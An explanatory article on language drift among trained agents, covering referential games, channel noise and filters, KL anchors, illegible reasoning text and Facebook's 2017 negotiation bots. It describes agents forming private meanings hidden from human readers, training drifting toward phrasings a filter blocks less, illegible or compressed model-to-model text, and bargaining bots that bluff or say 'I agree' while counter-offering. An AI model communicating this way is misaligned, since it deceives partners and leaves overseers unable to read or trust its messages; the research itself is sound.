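# Language drift among agents trained to communicate over noisy, limited or filtered channels

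## What is language drift, and what can a channel do to a message?

Language drift is the movement of a trained agent's messages away from human language in form, meaning or use. It can arise when developers take agents that already write a human language such as English and train them further on a task, rewarding them for success but not for writing it well. The agents often get better at the task while their messages become harder for people to follow. This matters to anyone who wants to supervise the agents by reading their messages to each other.

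A channel is whatever lies between the agent that sends a message and the agent that acts on it. It can garble words, drop them, limit their number, or contain a filter that blocks some messages. Whether a filter that blocks at random speeds up drift depends on what "random" means. The filter might block each message by chance, block each word by chance, or use a classifier whose mistakes only look random, and these put different pressures on the agents' wording.

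Researchers usually study drift with a referential game, also called a Lewis game after the philosopher David Lewis. One agent, the speaker, knows which of several pictures is the target and sends a description to a second agent, the listener, which picks a picture. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, ran the game on pairs of cartoon scenes of two characters, Mike and Jenny. For one camping scene, a speaker trained only to write captions sent "jenny is wearing a hat". A speaker that had the same kind of caption training and then practised the game for reward sent "it is camping camping", repeating the last word to the end of the message. On difficult pairs of pictures, the listener trained alongside the second speaker chose correctly in 82% of rounds, while the caption writer and its listener were correct in 78%. When people replaced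 the listener, they scored 62% with the drifted messages and 77% with the captions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second speaker learned by a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. A speaker's policy, π(m | x), is the probability that it sends message m in situation x. In each round the speaker draws a message from its policy, the listener picks a picture, and the speaker receives a reward r of +1 for a correct pick or −1 for a wrong one. The method then changes the speaker's internal weights θ in proportion to

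(r − b) × ∇θ log π(m | x).

The gradient term, ∇θ log π(m | x), is the direction to change the weights to make message m more probable. Many implementations subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the usual reward, to steady the learning. The update makes a message more likely in the same situation if its reward was higher than usual and less likely if it was lower, regardless of whether the message is in English.

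Rewards can also come in degrees. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so its English was rewarded only to the extent that it helped the second agent produce the correct German.

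No person takes part in these rounds. Training in which agents interact only with each other, or with copies of themselves, is called self-play, and the listener usually learns at the same time as the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues showed their listener the right answer after each round, while *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gave its listener only the reward. Either way, the two agents can settle on a private meaning for a message. In one test round of the cartoon game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly, so the sentence must have told that listener something beyond its English meaning. Drift can therefore change what a sentence means to the listener while leaving it fluent and true.

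### Two starting points

Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, divides research on communicating agents into what he calls machine-centred and human-centred work. In machine-centred work, the agents start without a language and invent a code. In human-centred work, they start with a natural language, usually English, and learn to use it for a task.

Most research on emergent communication, the signalling that agents develop through training on a task, is machine-centred. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, explain that the networks start with random parameters, so their first messages are random too, and a convention forms only because some messages happen to succeed. For comparison, Lazaridou and colleagues trained one such speaker to send ten-symbol messages using 100 meaningless symbols. On the difficult pairs,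 it reached 98% accuracy with its own listener, the best score of any speaker they tested, but 50% with people, the level expected by chance.

That code was never English, so although it is unreadable, it has not drifted. Only agents that start from human language can drift from it. Lee and colleagues call these agents *tabula inscripta*, a slate already written on, in contrast to agents that start as a blank slate. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses a formal definition that also measures drift as a distance from human language, and applies it to the reasoning text that a single language model writes for itself before answering. The paper studies unusual language that stays internally coherent and excludes degenerate cases, such as a model that repeats one token because a flawed scorer rewards it. For messages between agents, a wider definition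 that includes such cases is more practical, because a repeated word can carry information to a listener that trained on it.

A channel can also move pretrained agents away from English without any change to their weights. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of large language models cooperated on a fictional medical emergency in which every character of a message used up time. The agents could look back at earlier rounds, and in some conditions discuss them, but they received no reward training. One pair came to write "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of an alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Because the agents agreed on their conventions in conversation, the experiment cannot show how fast policy-gradient training would produce the same change.

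### What a channel can do to one sentence

*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, distinguishes noise in what agents perceive from noise in the messages they send. Only the second is channel noise. The table uses made-up examples to show how the main kinds of channel might alter the caption "jenny is wearing a hat".

| Channel | What reaches the listener | Can the listener tell that something is missing or wrong? | Can the speaker tell? |
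|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement noise | "mike is wearing a hat" | No, unless the result is odd | No |
| Erasure of words | "[gap] is wearing a hat" | Yes, and where | No |
| Random blocking of whole messages | Nothing | Yes, if it was expecting a message | Only if the channel reports the block |
| Cap of two words | "jenny hat" | Only if it knows of the cap | Yes, if it shortened the message itself |
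| Vocabulary without "wearing" | "jenny has a hat" | Only if it knows which words are unavailable | Yes, if it knows the permitted words |
| Wording-dependent filter | Nothing, though "jenny has a cap on" might pass | Yes, if it was expecting a message, but not the cause | Not from one block, unless the channel reports it; rewards over many rounds can reveal a pattern |

Replacement noise swaps symbols for other symbols. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which each symbol has the same independent chance ε of turning into a different symbol, drawn uniformly from the rest of the alphabet. The damaged message keeps its full length and contains only legitimate symbols. A listener that knows English might notice an error in "jenny is tent a hat", but not in "mike is wearing a hat". In an invented code where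 every string has a meaning, the listener can't detect a replacement from the message alone.

With erasure, the listener can see where symbols are missing. Vital and colleagues give each symbol a fixed probability of being replaced by a special "unknown" mark, and the listener learns to work with the remaining symbols. The speaker never finds out which symbols were lost and sees only the outcome of the round. A channel that deleted symbols without leaving a mark would be harder on the listener, which could no longer tell where they were missing. The literature uses "noisy channel" for both swapping and erasure. Brandizzi defines the term as symbol swapping, while the channel in Vital and colleagues' noisy game only masks symbols.

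Random blocking can act on words or on whole messages. If each word disappears with probability q, the channel is the erasure channel just described. If each whole message disappears with probability p, the listener gets everything or nothing. A message's length affects its chance of arriving whole only when blocking acts on words. With q at 10%, all five words of "jenny is wearing a hat" arrive about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and a ten-word sentence arrives whole about 35% of the time. With p at 10%, either sentence arrives 90% of the time. The designer must also decide whether the listener guesses, waits or forfeits the round when a message is blocked, because that choice determines the reward the speaker learns from.

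A cap works before transmission, so the speaker has to fit its meaning into the space allowed, and the listener receives everything it sends. Some caps are hard limits, while others take time away from the speaker for each character used. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deducted one second per character, with 150 seconds for a round in their strict condition. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to keep to a given number of words. Under a one-word limit, GPT-4o made up names such as "Laptopcat" for photographs. A cap that cuts off a finished message at the limit is different, because the speaker may not know that the end never arrived.

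The last kind of channel contains a filter whose chance of blocking a message, f(m), depends on how the message is phrased. Blind blocking of whole messages is the special case in which f(m) equals p for every m. Suppose a classifier meant to block a forbidden topic also blocks "jenny is wearing a hat" 30% of the time and "jenny has a cap on" 5% of the time. Both sentences are harmless, so each block is a false positive. The errors may look random to an engineer reading a log of blocked messages, and nobody could tell from a single round that the filter depends on phrasing. Over many rounds, however, the second phrasing earns more reward, so policy-gradient training pushes the agents toward it.

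### Redundancy, compositionality and legibility

How much a channel harms a message depends partly on the message's redundancy, meaning information that is repeated or spread out so that part of the message is enough. English is quite redundant. "Two elephants" marks the plural in both the number and the ending, so a reader who loses one can still recover the plural from the other. Redundancy requires more possible messages than meanings. As Galke and Raviv point out, an alphabet of k symbols allows kⁿ different messages of length n, and longer messages give the listener more ways to tell meanings apart. Vital and colleagues use 20 symbols and messages of ten, which makes about 10 trillion possible messages for roughly a million images. With that many available, a speaker can give each image a message that remains recognisable after several symbols are lost.

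A code is compositional if parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning. In Galke and Raviv's example, "small cats", the size, the animal and the plural each have their own piece. Kuciński and colleagues illustrate the idea with two letters and four objects. If aa means red square, ba red circle, ab green square and bb green circle, the first letter gives the shape and the second the colour. If the codes for the two circles are then swapped, so that bb means red circle and ba green circle, the new code is just as precise, but neither circle's message can be read letter by letter in the old way, and going from a red circle to a red square changes both letters. When noise flips one letter in the first code, the listener gets one feature wrong. In the second code, flipping the first letter can turn a red circle (bb) into a green square (ab), which gets both features wrong.

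Legibility is how well an outside reader, human or model, can recover what a message means. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by having people act as the listener. Sullivan and Koller used three small outside models as readers. They cut each reasoning text off at successive points, gave the models each fragment without the original question, and checked how often the models guessed the answer the writer went on to give. A guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so a clear argument for a wrong conclusion still counts as legible.

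A message can have one of these three properties without the others. The four-object code above is perfectly compositional, but someone without the key can't understand it. Redundancy can even make a message less legible. When Lee and colleagues trained their French-to-English agent without a length limit, it tended to repeat the same token, so they had to cap its messages at the length of the French source. Such repetition may well help a message survive a bad channel, but it does not produce readable English.

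This is why experiments with noisy channels provide only limited evidence about drift. Carmeli and colleagues observe that most work on emergent communication trains simple agents from scratch, and the noise studies by Kuciński and colleagues and by Vital and colleagues both do so. Such studies can show which codes withstand random loss, but not whether loss makes a speaker drift from English, because their agents never learned English. The messages in Kuciński and colleagues' experiments are also far simpler than ordinary language, using two symbols to convey two features, such as shape and colour.

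A pretrained speaker also starts its search with English sentences, whereas for an agent trained from scratch, one arbitrary convention is about as good a starting point as another. Early rewards therefore make particular English sentences more or less likely, and those sentences already contain some redundancy. Training with noise might then help preserve the speaker's English, or it might favour cruder protection such as saying "hat" four times. The experiments with agents trained from scratch are compatible with both outcomes.

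## Why does task reward pull messages away from ordinary language?

Agents drift because a task reward depends only on the outcome of a round, and many codes besides English lead to the same outcome. The speaker and listener adapt to each other as they learn, so together they can change what a word means without losing reward. After such a change, the reward gives them no incentive to return to the word's English meaning.

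### A code with two words

Suppose a speaker knows only the words "hat" and "tent". The target is a hat in half the rounds and a tent in the other half, and both agents earn +1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one.

| | Listener reads the words as in English | Listener has swapped the two meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses the words as in English | +1 | −1 |
| Speaker has swapped the two meanings | −1 | +1 |

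If both agents swap the meanings, they succeed in every round, as they did in English, but a person reading their messages would pick the wrong picture every time.

The agents can't simply jump from one code to the other, because every round fails if only one of them swaps. But agents in training choose words with probabilities, so they can move gradually. Let s be the probability that the speaker uses the English word for the target, and l the probability that the listener reads a word in its English sense. The average reward is

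(2s − 1) × (2l − 1).

If both agents swap, s becomes 1 − s and l becomes 1 − l, and the product stays the same. Either agent gains by moving closer to English when s and l are both 90%, and by moving further from it when both are 45%. Reward therefore preserves the words that the agents already use well, but where their English is unreliable, it strengthens whichever convention happens to be ahead.

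*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) started a Lewis game with agents whose English was shaky in this way. After pretraining, the pair scored about 65% both on the task and on a measure of how well the speaker's words matched their intended meanings. With further training on the game alone, the listener learned to reconstruct some objects correctly from messages that were wrong according to the original vocabulary.

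Full sentences can drift even more, because many of their words have little to do with the target. In "jenny is wearing a hat", the words "is" and "a" rarely help a listener choose between two pictures. A speaker can drop or repeat them without losing reward, even if both agents use nouns correctly.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) argues that freezing the listener largely prevents changes of meaning, because the listener keeps interpreting messages as it learned to from its original training data. The speaker can still exploit quirks in how that listener responds. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) reports a related problem with a speaker that described coloured shapes. The speaker succeeded with its training listener even in new games, but did worse with a separately trained listener, and its wording moved away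 from phrases such as "blue circle".

In Lazaridou and colleagues' cartoon game, replacing the adapting listener with a frozen one raised human listeners' success with one reward-trained speaker from 69% to 75%. With another speaker, which practised captioning and the game at the same time, human success went from 71% to 68%, a difference small enough to be chance. Freezing the listener seems to help some speakers, but it does not guarantee that people will understand them.

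### What a KL penalty holds in place

An anchor is any part of training that holds messages close to natural language. The standard one is a KL penalty, which changes the quantity that training maximises from the average reward to

E[R(m)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

R(m) is the reward that message m earns in a given situation, and E stands for the average over the messages the agent sends. The agent's current policy is π. The reference model, π0, is the model trained on human language from which reward training starts. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are:

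KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(m) · log[π(m)/π0(m)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero if the agent writes exactly as the reference model does, and it grows as the agent sends messages that the reference model would rarely send.

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities π(m) must add up to one, so the derivation adds that condition with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to each π(m) to zero:

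R(m) − β·(log[π(m)/π0(m)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(m) gives

π(m) ∝ π0(m)·exp(R(m)/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and is used because the right-hand side must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

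For example, suppose the reference model sends "jenny is wearing a hat" once in 100 messages and "camping camping" once in 10,000. If both earn the same reward, the English sentence stays 100 times as likely. But if "camping camping" earns 0.8 on average and the English sentence 0.3, the balance depends on β. With β at 0.1, the difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "camping camping" by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which makes it roughly one and a half times as likely as the English sentence. With β at 0.2, the factor is only about 12, and the English sentence remains about eight times as likely. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.11.

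Only differences in reward between messages matter here, because normalizing the probabilities cancels any amount added equally to every reward. Messages with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them, so a KL penalty works well against drift that earns no extra reward. It fails to prevent drift when an unusual message earns enough more reward than a normal one.

The formula also treats the rewards as fixed, although in self-play they depend on what the listener has learned. If the listener has already swapped "hat" and "tent", the swapped word gets a reward of +1 and the correct English word gets −1. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the swapped word by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, which would outweigh almost any advantage the English word has under the reference model. The anchor makes the pair less likely to swap the words in the first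 place, but it can't undo a swap the listener has already learned if it applies only to the speaker.

The penalty also doesn't measure how the listener understands a message. "Mike has a hat" is good English and true of the target, so a speaker who sends it incurs little penalty, even if the agents have given the sentence a private meaning.

### Three types of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three types of drift, each with its own measure. All the examples come from their speakers.

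| Type | What moves away from human language | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | "mike is jenny on the the tent" | Log-probability of the message under a pretrained language model that does not see the picture |
| Semantic | The literal fit between words and target | "the tent is in the tree", with "tree" used for the ground | Log-probability under a captioning model that sees the picture; overlap with human captions |
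| Pragmatic | What the message conveys to its listener, compared with what a person would take from it | "Mike has a hat", sent when it was true of both pictures | Success rate of the trained listener minus that of human listeners |

For the two log-probability measures, a score closer to zero means less drift. The caption writer, which had no reward training, scored −8.7 on the structural measure. The speaker that went on to train for reward without a KL penalty, and ended up repeating "camping", scored −442, while a third speaker with the same reward training plus the penalty scored −11.8. Overlap with human captions followed the same pattern. Ignoring common function words, 81% of the caption writer's words also appeared in human captions of the picture, compared with 33% for the speaker without the penalty and 70% for the speaker with it.

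The penalty did less for understanding. Human listeners succeeded in 69% of rounds with the penalised speaker, compared with 62% without the penalty and 77% with plain captions. The speaker's own listener succeeded in 79%. For the camping scene, the penalised speaker sent "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but describes the scene wrongly.

These measures overlap because a model conditioned on the picture also assigns low probability to a garbled message. A low semantic score may therefore only reflect bad grammar. Neither log-probability depends on the other picture, so neither can show whether a message helps a person tell the two apart.

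To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to choosing among captions that people had written for the target picture. Its messages were therefore always fluent and true. They then let the reward adjust more and more of the two agents:

| What the reward could change | Trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
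| Also the speaker's image-processing network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image-processing network | 96% | 88% |

As the agents got better at the game, people got slightly worse at understanding them, even though every sentence was human English. The gap between the trained listener's success rate and people's is only a rough measure of private meaning, since people and networks also differ in visual ability and general knowledge. In the first row, people did better than the trained listener.

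These results date from 2020 and come from small recurrent networks that learned their English from captions of about 10,000 cartoon scenes. Modern language models start with far more English, so the effects may differ in size, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of network.

### Drift in a model's reasoning text

In an October 2026 preprint, Sullivan and Koller analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reasoning text itself receives no reward, just as the wording of a message receives none in a referential game.

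They define the drift of a model π as the average, over prompts x, of

KL(P(· | x)‖π(· | x)),

where P is the probability that human language gives to each combination of reasoning and answer. Nobody can compute P. The proofs only require that it exists and gives every possible text some probability, however small.

The first theorem shows that drift can grow without limit during reinforcement learning while the reward never falls. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the best answer. As the share of that policy grows, the reward rises and the drift goes to infinity. The second theorem shows that drift has a finite limit in supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce fixed examples, as long as the model fits those examples at least as well as it did at the start. The third theorem shows that any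 cap on drift also limits the reward, because loosening the cap always allows a higher reward.

The first theorem shows only that drift is possible. It covers every sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no training algorithm would produce. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this limitation and add that a particular supervised run might well drift more than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

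The third theorem has a different weakness, which is that its conclusion can hold when only the answers change. The best policy always gives the right answer, while human language always leaves some probability for wrong ones, and this alone makes the KL infinite. Suppose people who reason a certain way reach the right answer 99% of the time. A model that writes the same reasoning but errs only once in a million attempts has a drift of about 0.08. Each further tenfold cut in its errors adds about 0.02, so the drift can grow without limit while the reasoning stays the same.

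Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that if a model writes human-like reasoning for a task people usually get wrong and then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something else. That is a fair reply for very hard tasks, but it does not apply where ordinary reasoning already leads to the right answer, as in school arithmetic.

Their KL also runs in the opposite direction to the one in the training penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the version that averages over the model's own texts the reverse KL, and the training penalty is of this kind. Sullivan and Koller's drift is a forward KL, which averages over human texts. The two can disagree completely:

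- A model that never uses half of what people would write, but keeps the other half in its original proportions, has infinite drift by their definition. Its training penalty, with human language as the reference, is a KL of only 0.69.
- A model that writes normally half the time, and otherwise sends one string that people would write with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, has a drift of at most 0.69. Its KL in the training penalty is about 22.

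For a reader of the messages, the second model is clearly the more worrying one, and only the training penalty picks it out.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters for the third theorem. Suppose a reference model solves a problem in 8% of attempts. A policy that reproduces only the successful attempts, in their original proportions, is always right and writes nothing that the reference model would not write. Its KL in the training penalty is 2.5, the natural logarithm of 1/0.08. By the formula for the anchored solution, a model trained with β at 0.1 could reach more than 99.9% accuracy on this problem. A cap on the reverse KL therefore need not reduce reward, provided that the reference model sometimes succeeds. If it almost never does, the penalty for success is much larger, and training may not find a successful attempt to reinforce.

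### The arithmetic experiment

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift occurs on such unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning only has to make good attempts more frequent if a model can already solve a task. Otherwise, the model has to discover new behaviour during training, and it may pick up new ways of writing in the process.

They tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using three small models with no earlier instruction training: a Llama and a Gemma model of about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen model of 1.5 billion. They trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised learning on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each method. Before this training, Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases, but it often went on to invent further questions, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama's and Gemma's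 first answers were right in only 6% and 2% of cases.

To compare the two methods, Sullivan and Koller gave their three outside readers between none and nine-tenths of a reasoning text. At each cut-off, the researchers subtracted the legibility of the supervised model's texts from that of the reinforcement-learning model's texts, then took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the reinforcement-learning model's texts were harder to follow.

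| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training | Relative legibility, best versions | Relative legibility, versions of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The areas add up differences along the whole text, so −0.24 does not mean that readers guessed correctly 24 percentage points less often. The last column addresses the possibility that less accurate models simply write worse.

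The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models are not enough to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two in size and pretraining as well as in ability to solve the problems. A better test would train the same model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The measure may also exaggerate the drift. In one published example, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning restates how many customers bought DVDs before calculating, while the supervised model calculates from the first line. A reader who sees only the first third of the text learns less from the restatement than from the calculation, even though the restatement is in plain English. Two other examples do show real changes in meaning, though a person can still follow both. When asked for the price of a dog's grooming, the Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and gave the correct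 $70 for the grooming. In another answer, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" to work out two fewer than 25.

Sullivan and Koller also had models from different seeds read each other's texts. For Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), models trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than supervised models did, which suggests that each run developed its own habits. For Qwen, the difference was reversed (+0.56).

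The arithmetic experiment has no separate listener because the model that writes the reasoning also uses it, and that model can still see the question. In a referential game, the message is the listener's only clue to the target, and the listener may change its interpretation as it learns. The arithmetic results therefore support one part of the mechanism, that reward doesn't depend on wording, but they don't test how two agents adapt to each other.

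### Evidence that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only success and applied no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model and kept more of their earlier skills.

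Shenfeld and colleagues think this happens because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produces itself. This can only raise the probability of outputs the model already sometimes produces, so when many solutions would succeed, it tends to find one close to the model's starting behaviour. Supervised training moves the model towards its examples, which may be far from that behaviour. In a smaller experiment with images of handwritten digits, they chose supervised examples as close as possible to the starting model's behaviour, and supervised training then caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

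This can be reconciled with the arithmetic experiment. The supervised models there learned from readable worked solutions, so their readable writing is unsurprising. Supervised training on strange text would produce strange text. Shenfeld and colleagues measured performance on standard tests and did not check whether people could follow the models' writing.

Shenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that a speaker agent with good English should keep most of it, as long as the listener stays fixed and English works well enough for the task. If the listener is still learning, the nearest successful code can move in small steps. They did not test that case.

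### Hard-to-read reasoning in recent models

Drift also appears in larger and more recent models. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." The testing organisation METR found the passage in an evaluation.

Language mixing is a milder and better-studied case. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tracks a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before this training, 25% of its answers to English problems mixed English and Chinese. The share rose to 66% after 400 steps, dipped to 58% after 600 and reached 100% by step 1,800. At the first four checkpoints, mixed answers scored higher on average than answers in a single language. The training method reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it favored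 the mixed ones.

The scores do not fully explain the rise. At step 1,200, answers in one language scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, but the model had stopped producing them entirely by the next checkpoint. A habit may persist after the advantage that created it is gone, although one training run is not enough to establish this.

Mixing languages can be useful in itself. When Li and colleagues prevented a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, from switching out of Chinese on a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, though the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether mixing counts as drift in their sense, because bilingual people also switch languages. But for a supervisor who reads only one of the languages, mixing has much the same effect as drift.

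In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning of several models with their final answers. The reasoning mixed languages more as the problems got harder, while the answers mostly stayed in the user's language. They attribute the difference to training that supervises or rewards the final answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. The mechanism predicts this difference, but they did not test their explanation by changing the reward. DeepSeek did reward its R1 model for keeping to one language, which somewhat reduced its accuracy.

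Two models may not need joint training to exchange text that people struggle to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, prompted models to compress documents without regard for human readers. The compressed texts combined several languages with symbols and emojis. University students answered fewer questions correctly from these texts than from the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

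Models could often read each other's compressed texts too, but their accuracy varied. On one reading test, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of questions correctly from the original documents, 90% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 70% from Kimi's. A KL penalty would discourage such writing, because a typical reference model assigned each token, or word fragment, a probability about 20 times lower than in ordinary text.

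The results of Zhu and colleagues also show a limit of tests that use models as readers. A capable model might easily follow a drifted message and rate it as legible when a person could barely understand it. The small models in the arithmetic experiment may be less prone to this error, but only a test with human readers could show how closely the models' judgements match people's.

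## What happened to the language of negotiation agents?

Agents in a referential game succeed or fail together, whereas negotiating agents both benefit from a deal but compete over its terms, so each can gain by misleading the other. The most famous case of language drift comes from a negotiation game. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook's AI research laboratory to bargain in English over books, hats and balls.

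### The Facebook experiment

Each round had between five and seven items. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and the two agents could never both score 10. They exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each separately entered the division it thought they had agreed on. If the entries conflicted, both scored zero. They could also give up after ten turns, in which case both scored zero.

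Lewis and colleagues first paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play the game with each other. This gave them 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. An average dialogue had 6.6 turns of about eight words, and 80% ended in a deal. They then trained a small recurrent network to predict the words of these dialogues and the final division of the items. It wrote fluent English but conceded too easily.

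Lewis and colleagues trained the network to bargain harder by having one copy negotiate with another, using REINFORCE with the agent's points as the reward. They found that updating both copies "led to divergence from human language". They limited this by updating only one copy, keeping the other fixed as the original model trained to imitate people, and by making one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. The paper does not measure the divergence that occurred when both copies were updated, or give an example of it.

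Even with both safeguards, the model's perplexity on messages that people had written, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues caution that this need not mean worse English, because the agent may have made different strategic choices about what to say. For example, an agent that concedes less will be worse at predicting people's concessions.

They also tried rollouts, which change how the agent chooses a message but not its weights. The agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the best expected score. The table shows how each version did against people who believed they were bargaining with another person.

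| Agent | Average score, agent against person | Rounds ending in a deal | Agent's average score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 4.7 against 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 against 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Supervised with rollouts | 5.2 against 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 against 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

In negotiations with people, Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents outperformed the supervised ones only in rounds that ended in a deal, though the paper claims this without that qualification. When failed rounds are counted as zero, reinforcement learning alone lowered the average score from 4.7 to 4.3. The same agent had beaten the fixed partner by 7.1 to 4.2. It had learned to keep rephrasing one demand, which worked on that partner because it gave in easily, but people often preferred to walk away with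 nothing.

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts also developed a habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, such phrases usually come near the end, when the partner rarely bargains any further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent used them because its model of the partner then predicted acceptance. This is a small case of pragmatic drift, since the agent used ordinary English phrases of acceptance without accepting the offer.

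The agents also learned to bluff. In one round, an agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, then offered to settle for the hats and collected all 10 points. People bluff in the same way, so this deception is not drift. Someone who reads English can understand every message and still be misled about what the agent values.

### The story that Facebook shut the bots down

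At the end of July 2017, newspapers reported the divergence as machines escaping control. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. The bots had produced lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

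Facebook did not shut the experiment down out of fear. According to Kahn, the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that a new language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's five authors, objected to the coverage in a post on 31 July. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017) summarises him as saying that the team had reprogrammed the bots to use English. The dates also count against the shutdown story, since the paper appeared in June, weeks before the headlines, and already described the fixed partner and the supervised updates.

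Some corrections added a new mistake. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) quotes a radio host who thought Facebook had ended the program because the bots failed to negotiate. The published agents could negotiate, and few of the people who bargained with them seemed to notice that they were machines. The same article reports Batra's simpler explanation that the researchers had not rewarded the bots for writing as people normally do.

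The language was not designed to hide anything, because the reward did not depend on who else could read the messages. Kahn suggests that the bots adopted it because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. But the reward in the paper did not penalize extra words, so a need for brevity can't explain the change. A sufficient explanation is that odd wording did not lower the agents' reward once both had adapted to it. Reading the repeated "i" as a number is also a guess, since Lewis and colleagues published no test of how the partner interpreted it.

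### When opposed interests prevent a shared code

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether bargaining agents that started without a code would develop one. The agents played a similar game over peppers, cherries and strawberries, with two possible channels. One carried proposed divisions of the items, which had meanings fixed by the rules and took effect if the partner accepted them. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols that had no meaning at the start and no effect on the outcome. Economists call this cheap talk. When only the symbols were available, each agent still made proposals, but its partner could not see them.

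Cao and colleagues rewarded some pairs of agents for their own points and other pairs, which they call prosocial, for the total points of both agents. They compared each pair's total with the best total that any division could have achieved:

- **Self-interested agents** reached 77% of the best total with no communication and 75% with symbols alone. With both channels open they reached 87%. The symbols seem to have contributed little of that gain, because with proposals alone the middle half of the results covered the same range, from 81% to 95%.
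- **Prosocial agents** reached 95% with no communication, 93% with proposals alone and 99% with symbols alone.

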